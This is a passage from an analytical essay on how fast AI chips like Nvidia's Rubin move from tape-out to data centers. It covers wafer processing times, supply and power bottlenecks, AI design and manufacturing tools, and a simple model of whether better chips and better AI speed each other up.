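TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper *Liberty Times*, reported the three plans for TSMC and the final design. SemiWiki describes the January presentation, and Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) gives the start of shipments. SemiAnalysis, which compared Rubin with Jalapeño, puts Rubin's tape-out in about October 2025. It may be counting a revised version of the GPU, since the plan's deadline for the final design was March. Even counting from October, Nvidia took ten months to start shipping.

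The start of shipments is a better milestone than "full production", a term companies use loosely. Nvidia was "ramping into full production" in June, according to CMOtech Asia, and still was in late August, according to Verdict.

Developing six chips at once adds a risk, because a rack can't ship without every chip it needs. If each chip had an independent 90% chance of being ready on time, there would be only a 53% chance that all six were. Huang argued that Nvidia had to develop the chips together to keep up with the growth of AI models.

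Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest cloud companies brought Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous generation, Grace Blackwell. Rubin uses the same basic rack as Blackwell, which probably helped. The first Blackwell racks were so delicate, according to Lockwood (2026) in *GTC 2026 recap*, that an engineer who pushed in a server tray too hastily could bend a pin, and the whole rack then had to go out of service for repair. Rubin Ultra will also be available in a new rack called Kyber, which runs at 800 volts instead of about 50 and draws several hundred kilowatts. Data centers may need longer to install it.

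A new GPU can run existing models for users as soon as it is working, but a model trained on it comes much later. Microsoft first got a GB200 rack running in October 2024. According to Lockwood, the first OpenAI model trained partly on such racks came out in December 2025, and the first trained entirely on them in February 2026. That delay of 14 to 16 months is longer than the time between Rubin's tape-out and its first shipments. It was not entirely due to the hardware, because the October 2024 rack was a very early one and OpenAI still had to collect enough racks, prepare and carry out the training run, and test the model.

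### Why a wafer takes months

A chip consists of many layers, with transistors at the bottom and wires above them. To make one layer, the factory typically coats the wafer with a thin film and then with a light-sensitive material called resist. A lithography machine shines light through or off a mask to print a pattern into the resist. Other machines wash away part of the resist, etch the film where it is bare, remove the remaining resist, clean the wafer and measure the result. Some layers need more than one mask because their lines are too close together to print at once.

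A 3-nanometer chip needs roughly 80 masks, each with a dozen or so steps, which makes about 1,000 steps in total. Quartz (2026) refers to thousands of production steps at TSMC. The factory has to do them in order because each layer is built on the one below it. Buying more machines lets it process more wafers at the same time, but each wafer still has to go through every step.

Printing takes little of this time. Wafers travel through the factory in boxes of 25. If a lithography machine prints 150 wafers an hour, it finishes a box in ten minutes, and 80 printings add up to about 13 hours. Some other steps, such as growing a film in a furnace, are slower, and the boxes also spend a lot of time waiting for a free machine.

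As a rule of thumb, a factory needs 1 to 1.5 days per mask, or 11 to 17 weeks for 80 masks. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, gave a range of 14 to 20 weeks for advanced wafers, plus about six weeks for packaging and testing.

The waiting is partly a consequence of high demand. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, jobs arrive at random at a single machine. If the machine is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times as long as the job itself:

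| Machine is busy | Average wait for a one-hour job |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 hour |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 hours |
| 95% | 19 hours |

A real factory plans its work, so its queues are less extreme, but waits still grow steeply as the machines approach full use. The most advanced lithography machines cost well over $100 million each, so the owner wants to keep them busy. A factory with more orders than it can handle therefore tends to be slow. It can process urgent boxes first, which gets the first samples of a new chip finished sooner, but the other boxes then wait longer.

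### Two trips through the factory

A new chip normally goes through the factory at least twice before customers receive it, once to provide samples for bring-up and once in quantity. Adding up the steps gives a rough schedule, in weeks:

| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Making the first masks | 3 | 6 |
| First wafers | 14 | 20 |
| Packaging and testing the samples | 3 | 6 |
| Bring-up | 8 | 16 |
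| Production wafers | 14 | 20 |
| Packaging and testing the products | 6 | 6 |
| Installation | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | **52** | **82** |

The wafer times come from the trade group, and the installation times are based on Rubin and Grace Blackwell. The times for masks, bring-up and sample packaging are rough assumptions. Rubin took about 50 weeks to get from tape-out to its first production shipments, and about four more to go into production at a large cloud company, so it was close to the fast schedule.

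This schedule is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' estimate that a factory can start printing a new design within weeks, because the chips then take months to finish.

A company can save some of this time by ordering production wafers before bring-up is over, at the risk of having to throw them away if the engineers find a serious fault. It can also ask the factory to hold some wafers once the transistors are finished. If a fault only requires different wiring, the factory can finish those wafers with new masks for the upper layers, without repeating the weeks of work on the lower ones. Nvidia does buy in advance, and its inventory had grown to $32 billion by July 2026 in preparation for Rubin's launch.

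### How many GPUs Nvidia's suppliers can make

The number of wafers a factory can finish each month (its capacity) doesn't depend on how long each wafer spends there (its latency). A factory that starts 30,000 wafers a month and takes four months for each has 120,000 in progress once it is up to speed, and finishes 30,000 a month. If the owner doubles the number of machines, the factory can finish 60,000 a month, but the first chip of a new design still takes four months. When the first Rubin rack can run therefore depends on latency, while how soon Rubin makes up a large part of the world's computing power depends on capacity.

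Nvidia doesn't publish how many GPUs it sells, and it gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for Rubin (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). But the number can be estimated from other figures, starting with Rubin's revenue of $20 billion in the three months to late October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia says each gigawatt of data center capacity filled with Rubin systems brings it about $40 billion in revenue, so $20 billion corresponds to about half a gigawatt.

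Nvidia also expects a planned 4.25-gigawatt site in Portsmouth to hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or 353,000 per gigawatt. At that density, Nvidia would have sold about 176,000 Rubin GPUs in their first quarter, enough for about 2,400 racks. This estimate is rough because some customers buy GPUs without all of the equipment included in Nvidia's $40 billion figure.

Nvidia (2026) reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the same quarter, so most of it still came from Blackwell and other older products. At about $25 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell, the remaining $87.6 billion represents 3.5 gigawatts, which brings the quarter's total to about 4 gigawatts.

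If Nvidia sold 4 gigawatts of Rubin every quarter, it would need about 1.4 million GPUs each time. A Rubin GPU contains two large computing dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each with 12 memory dies on top of one another. The table gives rough figures for the silicon this takes:

| | Per GPU | Wafers per month for 1.4 million GPUs a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Computing dies | 2 dies of about 800 square millimeters | 22,000 |
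| Memory dies | 96 dies of about 120 square millimeters | 130,000 |
| Packaging base | 1 base of about 3,000 square millimeters | 29,000 |

These numbers are based on assumed yields of 42 good computing dies, about 350 good memory dies or 16 packaging bases per wafer. TSMC doesn't publish the monthly output of each node, so it is hard to say what share of its 3-nanometer wafers this would be. In 2025 TrendForce cited supply chain sources who expected Rubin to push that process to full capacity.

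Each Rubin GPU uses about seven times as much silicon for memory as for computing. PrefixRL and OpenAI's circuit work make the computing dies slightly smaller but don't reduce the number of memory dies.

ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers of a chip. It sold 44 of them in 2024. Suppose a computing wafer needs 20 EUV printings, a memory wafer needs five, and a machine prints 150 wafers an hour for three quarters of the time. Each machine would do about 81,000 printings a month, so the computing dies would need five or six machines and the memory dies another eight. Nvidia could therefore grow for some time on a fraction of ASML's output, though makers of phone chips, general-purpose processors, other AI chips and ordinary memory also need the machines.

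### Which shortage holds Nvidia back

In August 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's business doubling in the following fiscal year. Nvidia expected to grow by only about 70%, because its suppliers couldn't provide more. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. By November Nvidia had raised its growth forecast to roughly 75%, according to Kerravala.

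Nvidia is also raising its prices, so revenue growth of 75% overstates the growth in the number of chips it sells. If its average price rose 10%, for example, it would be selling 59% more chips.

Nvidia has an interest in telling investors that demand exceeds supply, but its spending is consistent with that claim. Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, and Kress said in November that the supply agreements run through the end of the decade.

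Memory is probably the tightest part of the supply. In August, Kress spoke of "extreme pricing conditions in memory". Prices had risen more than Nvidia expected, and the company expected them to rise further in 2027. It therefore predicted that its gross margin would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the end of the fiscal year. Kress attributed much of the scarcity to the construction of AI data centers. The three large memory makers divide their factories between high-bandwidth memory and the ordinary memory used in phones and computers, so they can shift some production to AI within months, but they need new factories to increase it further.

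The possible limits differ in how quickly companies can raise them. The times in this table are typical ones, and individual projects can take much longer:

| Limit | Situation in 2026 | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers at the leading nodes | Part of Nvidia's general supply shortage | About a year to add machines to an existing building, 2 to 4 years for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | Also part of that shortage | 1 to 2 years |
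| High-bandwidth memory | Very high and rising prices | Months to convert existing lines, 2 to 3 years for a new factory |
| EUV machines | One manufacturer | A year or more from order to use |
| Data center buildings | Large sites under construction | 1 to 2 years |
| Electricity | Growing local opposition | Several years for a large new grid connection |

Expanding only one of these may not help. If memory makers doubled their output but packaging capacity stayed the same, some of the memory would go unused. The critical path applies to capacity in the same way, which explains why a company might sign long-term agreements with all its suppliers at once.

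### Electricity and the votes against data centers

The chips Nvidia sells each quarter need 4 gigawatts of power. The first phase of the Portsmouth site, which OpenAI will use, would take little more than one quarter's sales. Nvidia expected the smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI to grow from about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 at the end of 2026.

Power does not seem to be the main limit on Nvidia's sales yet. If many customers had nowhere to plug in their GPUs, they would delay their orders, and Nvidia would have unsold chips. Customers also have a strong financial reason to prepare their buildings early. According to Lockwood, Microsoft spent $3.3 billion on a 450-megawatt data center for Blackwell GPUs. By Nvidia's figure of $25 billion per gigawatt, the equipment inside would cost about $11 billion. Leaving that equipment idle to save money on the building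 would be a poor decision, especially since one analysis cited by Lockwood found that a GPU's computing time loses 70 to 80% of its value in two years.

But power could become the main limit as chip supply grows. Nvidia secured the land, power and building shell at Portsmouth through a partnership with SoftBank Energy. Kress's main explanation for Nvidia's support of AI labs was their limited access to credit, so the deal doesn't prove that sites are scarce.

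Local opposition is growing too. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states, which would restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

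The votes will hardly affect the Rubin racks that Nvidia ships this winter, because their owners chose the sites long ago. They are more likely to affect chips that reach customers in 2028 or later. A developer can move to another town or country, but then has to negotiate again for land and a grid connection, which could easily take more time than AI saves in chip design.

When electricity is limited, a more efficient chip has the same effect as additional power. Huang said that "throughput per watt is revenue". Nvidia says Rubin has 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Grace Blackwell Ultra, but that figure must be for particularly favorable conditions. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño beat Blackwell by less than a factor of two in peak work per watt, yet it produced more text per megawatt than Rubin did in Rubin's first published results.

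### Calculating the masks

AI might speed up chip manufacturing as well as design. The best-known attempt is in computational lithography, the calculation of mask shapes that print correctly.

A mask can't simply copy the finished drawing, because the details on a chip are so small that light blurs them, rounding corners and shortening lines. Suppose a line should be 40 nanometers long, but a 40-nanometer shape on the mask (scaled to the chip's size) prints as only 34. The software might lengthen the shape to 46, calculate that it would print as 41, and settle on 45. But the longer shape also changes the light that reaches the neighboring lines, so the software has to adjust those too and then recheck the first. It does this for billions of shapes on dozens of masks, which end up full of small bumps and notches that aren't in the original drawing.

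Nvidia's cuLitho moves this calculation from ordinary processors to GPUs. Most of it is conventional physics, so it is more an example of AI chips helping to make chips than of AI doing so. Two very different results are in circulation:

| Factory owner | Reported gain from cuLitho |
|---|---|
| TSMC | 20 to 50% better cost-effectiveness or cycle time |
| Samsung | Up to 20 times the performance |

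The two companies probably measured different things. Nvidia says TSMC's figure compares GPUs and ordinary processors at the same cost of ownership. A GPU system that is much faster but also much more expensive would look far better if only speed were compared. In addition, Samsung's figure is a maximum.

Nvidia uses "cycle time" to mean the time the mask calculation takes, but chipmakers also use the term for the months a wafer spends in the factory. If the calculation takes ten days, halving that time saves five days, and making the calculation 20 times faster saves nine and a half. The wafers still go through the same steps as before.

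Not all of those days may come off the chip's schedule, because the factory needs the masks for the lowest layers first and the masks for the top wires only months later. If it starts the wafers as soon as the first masks are ready, only the calculations for those masks delay the chip. Faster calculation could be more valuable if engineers use the spare computing power for more elaborate mask shapes, which print more accurately and leave fewer faulty chips.

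### From days to milliseconds

Simulations of materials and machines have sped up by much larger factors, and AI contributes more directly to these speedups. The usual method is to run a conventional simulation many times and train a neural network to predict its results. The network, called a surrogate model, can then approximate the result for a new case almost immediately.

Nvidia supplies a software package for this, PhysicsNeMo. Chipmakers etch and deposit films in chambers filled with reactive gases. Simulating a chamber takes days because the gas flow, heat and chemistry all affect one another, but Nvidia says a surrogate model does it in milliseconds. According to Nvidia's *Using AI Physics for Technology Computer-Aided Design Simulations*, the memory maker SK Hynix uses PhysicsNeMo to predict how a surface changes as it is etched. SK Hynix's network treats the surface as a mesh of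 connected points and learns how fast each one moves, which cut the simulation time from hours to milliseconds.

Samsung engineers simulate how heat spreads through a chip or package and where it might warp. Their surrogate model divides the area into small regions, predicts the temperature and deformation in each, and combines the results. *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속* (박, 2026) reports from a conference in Seoul on November 9 that this takes between tens of seconds and a minute, compared with about a day on a many-core processor. The Samsung researcher Lee Seong-yeop gave the speedup as 1,000 to nearly 4,000 times. *Samsung speeds up chip simulation in collaboration with NVIDIA* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes Nvidia's figure of roughly 1,600 times for one case, which is consistent with these run times, since going from a day to a minute is a speedup of 1,440 times. Part of the gain came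 from a simpler grid and from the GPUs rather than from the neural network.

Chemistry simulations have gained less, but they calculate how electrons arrange themselves around atoms without relying on a trained approximation. This helps chemists predict, for instance, whether a new material will stick to silicon. Nvidia describes a calculation that took five days on 64 processor cores and now takes about two hours on one B200 GPU. TSMC and Samsung have both seen speedups of up to 50 times with the same software, according to Quartz and 快科技's *英伟达推出自主AI工程师* (2026). Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, says its simulations of surface shapes now run up to 35 times faster, so a study that once took a week is finished the same day.

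All of these tools shorten the engineering that comes before production. Chemists look for new materials and equipment makers design chambers years before a factory uses them to make a GPU. Samsung's heat simulation applies to a specific product, but engineers run it before the chip exists.

The time the tools save depends on how much physical testing remains. Suppose a team needs ten rounds to develop a new etching step, and each round consists of a three-day simulation and a seven-day test on real wafers. The project takes 100 days. With instant simulations, it still takes 70. The team can save more by trying thousands of settings on the computer and testing only the most promising ones. If that cuts the number of rounds to four, the project takes 28 days. But engineers still need some real tests, because a surrogate model is least reliable for cases that differ from its training data,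 and those are often the most interesting cases in a new process.

Samsung's tool could prevent a long delay in a similar way. If it shows before tape-out that a package will bend as it heats up, the engineers can fix the problem on the computer. Otherwise they might not discover it until bring-up, after the wafers have spent months in the factory.

### What could speed up the wafers themselves

A tool can shorten a wafer's time in the factory only by removing steps, speeding them up or reducing the waits between them. Production scheduling is the most promising tool for this, and TSMC runs it partly on Nvidia's H200 GPUs, according to Quartz. GamesBeat's *TSMC uses Nvidia AI to advance semiconductor design and manufactuing* (2026) reports that improving turnaround time is one of TSMC's stated aims in using Nvidia's technology.

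A scheduler decides which box of wafers goes to which machine next. This is hard because the same box returns to the same type of machine dozens of times. The scheduler may also have to decide whether a furnace that holds several boxes should start now, half empty, or wait an hour for another box. The better choice depends on what every nearby machine will need over the next few hours, and a faster computer can compare more options in the time available.

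Suppose a wafer spends 110 days in the factory and waits for 70 of them. If better scheduling cuts the waiting by 10%, the wafer comes out a week earlier. A new chip design goes through the factory twice, so customers could receive the chip two weeks earlier. Even perfect scheduling couldn't reduce each pass below the 40 days of processing. A factory with a long list of orders might use the improvement to start more wafers, which would fill the queues again.

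Breakdowns lengthen the queues too, because boxes pile up in front of a machine while it is down. Samsung plans to use more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs partly to predict when machines will need maintenance, according to Pipeline. If technicians can repair a machine before it fails, at a time when few boxes need it, wafers spend less time waiting.

Process control adds more capacity. TSMC uses machine learning to analyze hundreds of thousands of measurements and settings and keep its manufacturing steps more consistent. If 60% of the computing dies on a wafer work and better control raises this to 70%, the factory gets 17% more GPUs from the same wafers, without a new building or another lithography machine.

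The effect could be even more useful in memory, where one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of the 12 layers in a stack has a 98% chance of being good after assembly, 78% of stacks work. Raising that chance to 99% would increase the share to 89%, giving Nvidia's suppliers 13% more usable stacks far sooner than they could build another factory.

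## How much sooner the next chip could arrive

Rubin took about a year to get from tape-out to its first data centers, and a faster design process wouldn't have changed that. AI has mostly sped up the work before tape-out. The table compares what it has saved there so far:

| Case | Stage | Labor saved | Calendar time saved | Quality gained | In manufactured chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVCell (Nvidia) | Cell library | Nearly 80 person-months per port | Not published, 10 months at most | 14% of cells narrower, 4% wider | Very likely, but Nvidia names no chip |
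| PrefixRL (Nvidia) | Arithmetic circuits | None reported | None reported | Adders up to 25% smaller | Yes, in Hopper |
| AlphaChip (Google) | Floorplanning | Weeks or months per block | Not published | Shorter wires, though older programs may do as well | Yes, in several TPUs |
| AlphaEvolve (Google) | RTL and kernels | Months of kernel tuning | Not published | 1% less training time for Gemini | Google says its next TPU has one such circuit |
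| Verification agents (Nvidia and Cadence) | Verification | Up to five weeks per loop | Not published | Not measured | No chip named |
| Jalapeño (OpenAI) | RTL to tape-out | Not published | Probably some months | Main computing units 10% and 13% smaller | Yes, in samples |
| AMD's GPUs (OpenAI) | Key blocks | About seven months of a team's work | None shown | Up to 14% better PPA on those blocks | Taped out |
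| VerCore and Redwood | Whole small processors | Most of the design work | No comparable project | Only projections | No |

The labor column has many more entries than the calendar column because a company can time one step without knowing how long that step held up the rest of the project. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia also uses AI agents at the very start of a project to run many experiments that narrow down the possible architectures. Nvidia hasn't published any savings for that work.

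### The arithmetic of a faster step

Suppose a project's critical path takes a time T, and a share f of it becomes s times faster. That part shrinks from fT to fT/s, and the rest still takes (1 − f)T, so the new length is:

T(1 − f + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about parallel computers in 1967. Even if s is enormous, the project still takes at least (1 − f)T.

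In 2022 Dally described an AI program for physical design that maps how the supply voltage drops across a chip. According to Tom's Hardware, it takes three seconds, while a conventional tool takes three hours, so s is 3,600. If engineers then spend 21 hours changing the design before they need the next map, f is 3/24, and a round takes 21 hours instead of 24. The program is only 94% accurate, so engineers presumably still run the conventional tool before tape-out.

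For Jalapeño, just under 20 months passed between the first concept and the first silicon, and nine of them were between the first RTL and tape-out. That makes f 0.45. If AI shrank the nine months to almost nothing, about 11 would remain, so the project could be at most 1.8 times faster. The limit is lower if the clock stops later:

| End point | OpenAI's schedule | Nine months halved | Nine months almost gone | Largest speedup |
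|---|---|---|---|---|
| First silicon | 20 months | 15.5 months | 11 months | 1.8 times |
| First use in data centers | About 26 months | 21.5 months | 17 months | 1.5 times |
| Most of the output | About 36 months | 31.5 months | 27 months | 1.3 times |

AI may already have shortened the nine months. If the same work would normally have taken 18 months, the project would have needed 29 months to reach first silicon instead of 20, which would mean OpenAI made it 1.45 times faster. AI would account for only part of that speedup.

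The time saved by automating the port of a cell library depends heavily on f. Suppose a project takes 24 months, and the cells take ten months by hand or one night with NVCell, so s is about 300. If everyone else has to wait for the cells, f is 10/24 and NVCell shortens the project to 14 months. If the engineers draw the cells while their colleagues do longer work on the RTL, f is 0 and the project still takes 24 months. Nvidia saves the same 80 person-months of work in both cases.

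The formula gives too large a saving when another chain of work is nearly as long, because that chain then becomes the critical path.

For a large GPU, assume 24 months of design work, half of it verification, and then 12 months to get from tape-out to a data center. This is a simplification, but the 12 months are close to what Rubin needed:

| What AI speeds up | f | s | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
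| Verification | 1/3 | 2 | 30 months |
| All design work | 2/3 | 2 | 24 months |
| All design work | 2/3 | 10 | 14.4 months |
| All design work | 2/3 | Unlimited | 12 months |

Doubling the speed of all design work would save a year, and further progress in AI design tools could save at most one more. If AI was the main reason for Jalapeño's short schedule, OpenAI got close to the second row. No company has reported getting close to the third row for a full-size AI chip.

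### Nvidia's release dates since 2020

Nvidia already had NVCell in 2022, so its release dates give a rough test of these estimates:

| Generation | Launch | Production shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | May 2020 | May 2020 |
| Hopper (H100) | March 2022 | October 2022 |
| Hopper with new memory (H200) | November 2023 | Second quarter of 2024 |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | About December 2024 |
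| Blackwell Ultra | March 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Rubin | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | | 2027 (plan) |
| Feynman | | 2028 (plan) |

Nvidia moved to yearly releases in 2024, but its new architectures still arrive about every two years. The gaps between the launches of Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin were 22, 24 and 22 months. Nvidia fills the years between with improved versions. The H200 used the same GPU design as the H100 with larger and faster memory, and the Ultra versions extend the generation before them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, overstated the pace when he summed up the policy as "Every single year, brand new architecture" in the roadmap that Nvidia (2026) presented in March.

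The gaps between first production shipments shrank from 29 months to 26 and then 20, but a flaw delayed Blackwell by about three months, according to press reports. Nvidia had to change one of the chip's masks in 2024 to get more working chips per wafer. Without the delay, the last two gaps would both have been about 23 months.

The gaps between Nvidia's launches also varied a lot before it had these tools. It launched Pascal in April 2016, Volta in May 2017 and Ampere in May 2020, gaps of 13 and 36 months. With that much variation, an effect of a few months would be hard to detect.

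### What Nvidia credits

In a September 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of AI Computing* (2025), the host asked Huang whether Nvidia's use of AI had made the yearly cycle possible. Huang said it had, and that without AI it was "simply not possible to build what we build now". He said every chip designer at the company already worked with AI, but he gave no figure for the time saved.

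He wanted a yearly cycle for economic reasons. People were using AI more and each answer needed more computing, but transistors had stopped getting cheaper, so Nvidia had to get its gains from redesigning the processor, the GPU and the networking chips together. He spoke of working on six to eight chips a year.

Dally estimates that designing a GPU takes 3,000 person-years, so designing a new one every two years would occupy about 1,500 engineers. Designing one every year would occupy 3,000, not counting those working on other chips. If AI saved a fifth of the labor, it would free 600 of them, so Huang's claim is plausible for all of Nvidia's AI tools together. NVCell saves fewer than seven person-years each time Nvidia ports its library.

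### NVCell and the pace of new nodes

NVCell helps most when Nvidia moves to a new process node, and Nvidia's main data center GPUs have changed nodes only twice since Ampere. The Ampere A100 used TSMC's 7-nanometer process, Hopper and Blackwell used versions of its 5-nanometer process, and Rubin uses a 3-nanometer process.

Nvidia moved to 5 nanometers when NVCell was still new. In 2022, Tom's Hardware thought Dally was hinting that Nvidia had used NVCell for the move. Hopper was already launching by then, so its designers must have needed their cells well before that, when NVCell could lay out at most about 92% of a library.

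NVCell was much better by the time of Rubin, but Nvidia also had more time. TSMC began volume production at 3 nanometers at the end of 2022, and Nvidia taped out Rubin in August 2025, so even a team working by hand could have ported the library three times between those dates. The time available was actually shorter, because Nvidia uses improved versions of TSMC's processes, whose final rules come later. Still, it seems unlikely that the rest of the Rubin project would have spent ten months waiting for cells. My best estimate from these dates is that NVCell saved between zero and a few months, and that its main benefits were less labor and better cells.

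New nodes have become less frequent. TSMC started volume production at 7 nanometers in spring 2018, at 5 in spring 2020, at 3 in late 2022 and at 2 in late 2025, so the gap between nodes grew from about 24 months to 32 and then 36. Faster cell layout doesn't shorten these gaps, because engineers developing a node still have to test their changes on real wafers.

Large chips also have a reason to wait after a node opens. If faults are scattered at random over the wafer, the share of dies without any is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of faults per unit of area. With invented fault rates:

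| Faults per square centimeter | Phone chip, 1 square centimeter | GPU die, 8 square centimeters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, early on | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1, later | 90% | 45% |

Halving the fault rate hardly matters to the maker of the phone chip but more than doubles the number of perfect GPU dies. GPU designers can reduce this effect by switching off the faulty part of a die and selling the rest. They may still prefer an older node for a year or two, even if the library for the new one is finished.

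### How overlapping teams work

Like Meta, Nvidia works on several generations at once, so the time between releases can be shorter than the time one project takes. If a project takes 36 months, a single team releases a chip every 36 months. Three teams that start 12 months apart release one every 12 months, though each chip still takes 36 months.

Nvidia overlapped its chip projects long before it had AI tools. In the late 1990s it used three teams to release a graphics chip about every six months, although each chip took around 18 months. Its announcements show that its projects still overlap. In November 2025, Nvidia's engineers were testing Rubin silicon, according to VectorShift's *2026 q3 summary*, while Blackwell Ultra had just overtaken the original Blackwell systems in sales. By the following March, Rubin was in production, Rubin Ultra was taping out, and Feynman, which Nvidia had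 named a year earlier, was due in 2028.

Reusing existing designs makes it easier to overlap projects, because engineers can concentrate on the parts that change. Nvidia is keeping its current rack design, called Oberon, available for Rubin Ultra, and its roadmap has no successor to the Vera processor until Feynman. But when projects overlap, a late project delays the release of people the next one needs, as happened with Google's third TPU.

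If AI shortened Nvidia's projects from 36 months to 24, the three teams could release a chip every eight months. Or two teams could keep up the yearly pace while the third designed something else. Nvidia could also keep all three teams and the same release dates, but start each project a year later. The architects would then know more about the AI models their chip has to run, which could matter more to customers than an earlier launch. The release dates wouldn't change in that case, so steady two-year gaps between architectures don't prove that AI has saved no time.

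### What the rest of the industry can absorb

A finished GPU can also have to wait for other parts of its system. Nvidia designed the Kyber rack to connect 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs through a midplane, a large circuit board with the computers plugged into the front and the switches into the back. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that problems with this board had delayed the rack until 2028, and that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap after customers objected (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia denied the delay (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*), and in November it still described its roadmap as on track. If SemiAnalysis is right, finishing the GPU sooner would not help customers who want the larger rack, though others could use Rubin Ultra in the old one.

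Suppliers need notice too. Huang said in the 2025 interview that Nvidia had to start arranging wafers and memory a year ahead. Suppose Nvidia has booked them for August and AI gets the design ready in May. The first large shipments will still come in August or later, unless the suppliers can fill the orders earlier or Nvidia can take wafers and memory from its older products.

Software often takes longer to make full use of a chip than the chip takes to reach customers. In March 2026 Nvidia showed that software updates had raised the speed of AI services on an existing system from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000. That sevenfold gain is larger than most chip generations bring, and customers got it without replacing any hardware. If new chips came every six months, programmers would have to start on the next chip before they had found such improvements, unless AI also sped up the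 writing of kernels. OpenAI's experience with Jalapeño suggests that AI can do this.

Buyers don't have to replace everything when a new chip comes out. Huang said that cloud prices for Ampere GPUs, first shipped six years earlier, were rising. This seems to conflict with the steep loss of value in the analysis Lockwood cites, but a shortage can raise the price of old chips even when new ones do far more work. New generations also take time to spread. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* calls Rubin's ramp the fastest in Nvidia's history, yet Rubin made up only about a fifth of data center revenue that quarter.

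When releases are more frequent, a steady buyer gets more up-to-date chips on average. With a release every two years, the newest chip on sale is 12 months old on average. With yearly releases it is six months old, and with a release every six months it would be three months old. If performance doubles every year, roughly the pace Dally described, shortening the interval from two years to one gives the buyer 41% more performance on average. Shortening it from one year to six months adds another 19%. Both figures assume that every release is a full step forward, which the H200 was not.

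## Whether better chips and better AI speed each other up

If AI cut the time between chip generations from 20 months to 15, chips would improve faster. If the time then stayed at 15 months, progress would continue at that faster pace without accelerating further. A feedback loop would require AI running on the new chips to cut the time to the next generation below 15 months, and AI running on that generation to cut it again. No company has published measurements of a full cycle of this loop, so its strength can only be estimated.

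### A model of repeated generations

Let F be the physical time in each generation, for making and testing the chip, and D the time for designing it. AI makes the design work s times faster, and each generation multiplies performance by g. A generation then takes F + D/s months, and performance grows each month at the rate

ln(g) / (F + D/s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This applies the earlier schedule formula to one chip after another. Even with instant design, the rate can't exceed ln(g)/F.

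OpenAI's Jalapeño took 9 months from first RTL to tape-out, and the rest of the project up to first silicon took about 11. A few of those 11 months went into the architecture, which AI could also speed up, so setting F to 11 makes the limit somewhat too strict. If every generation doubles performance, the results are:

| Speed of design work (s) | Months per generation | Gain per year | Gain in ten years |
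|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 20 | 52% | 64 times |
| 2 times | 15.5 | 71% | 210 times |
| 10 times | 11.9 | 101% | 1,100 times |
| Unlimited | 11 | 113% | 1,900 times |

Even instant design raises the growth rate by a factor of only 1.8, but that is enough to make chips 30 times better after ten years than they would have been without it.

In this table s is fixed. In a loop it rises with every generation, and the question is by how much. The next table compares a strong loop, in which a chip with twice the performance lets AI design the next one twice as fast, with a weak loop, in which it speeds up design by only 7%:

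| Generation | No loop | Weak loop | Strong loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 20 | 19.4 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 18.8 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 17.8 | 11.6 |
| Total | 100 | 94 | 72 |

In the strong loop, design takes 9 months, then 4.5, then 2.25, and so on. Total design time never exceeds 18 months, however many generations follow. If chips needed no physical time, infinitely many generations would fit into those 18 months, which is the mathematical idea behind an "intelligence explosion". With 11 months of physical time in each generation, the loop speeds up for a few generations and then levels off.

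So far, better chips and better AI seem to speed each other up only weakly. AlphaEvolve's one measured reduction in Gemini's training time was 1%, and it came from improving software, not chips. Cheaper computing also does little for a design agent that already costs almost nothing to run. OpenAI's latest model, for example, could design a small processor for about $1 in tokens. A more capable model would help more, and better training chips make such models easier to produce. But new chips probably had little to do with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on one of OpenAI's processor tasks, since the two versions came out so close together.

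The model also describes a company that designs one chip at a time. Nvidia overlaps its projects, so its releases can be less than F months apart. But a chip can only help with designs that are unfinished when it starts running. With three overlapping teams, AI that runs on one release may contribute mostly to the third release after it. In that case, Nvidia has three interleaved loops, and the limit applies to each, with g as the gain over three releases.

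### Where the thousandfold gain came from

The performance gain from each chip generation matters as much as the time between generations. If generations stayed 20 months apart but each one tripled performance, performance would improve by 93% a year, almost as much as if design were ten times faster and each generation doubled performance.

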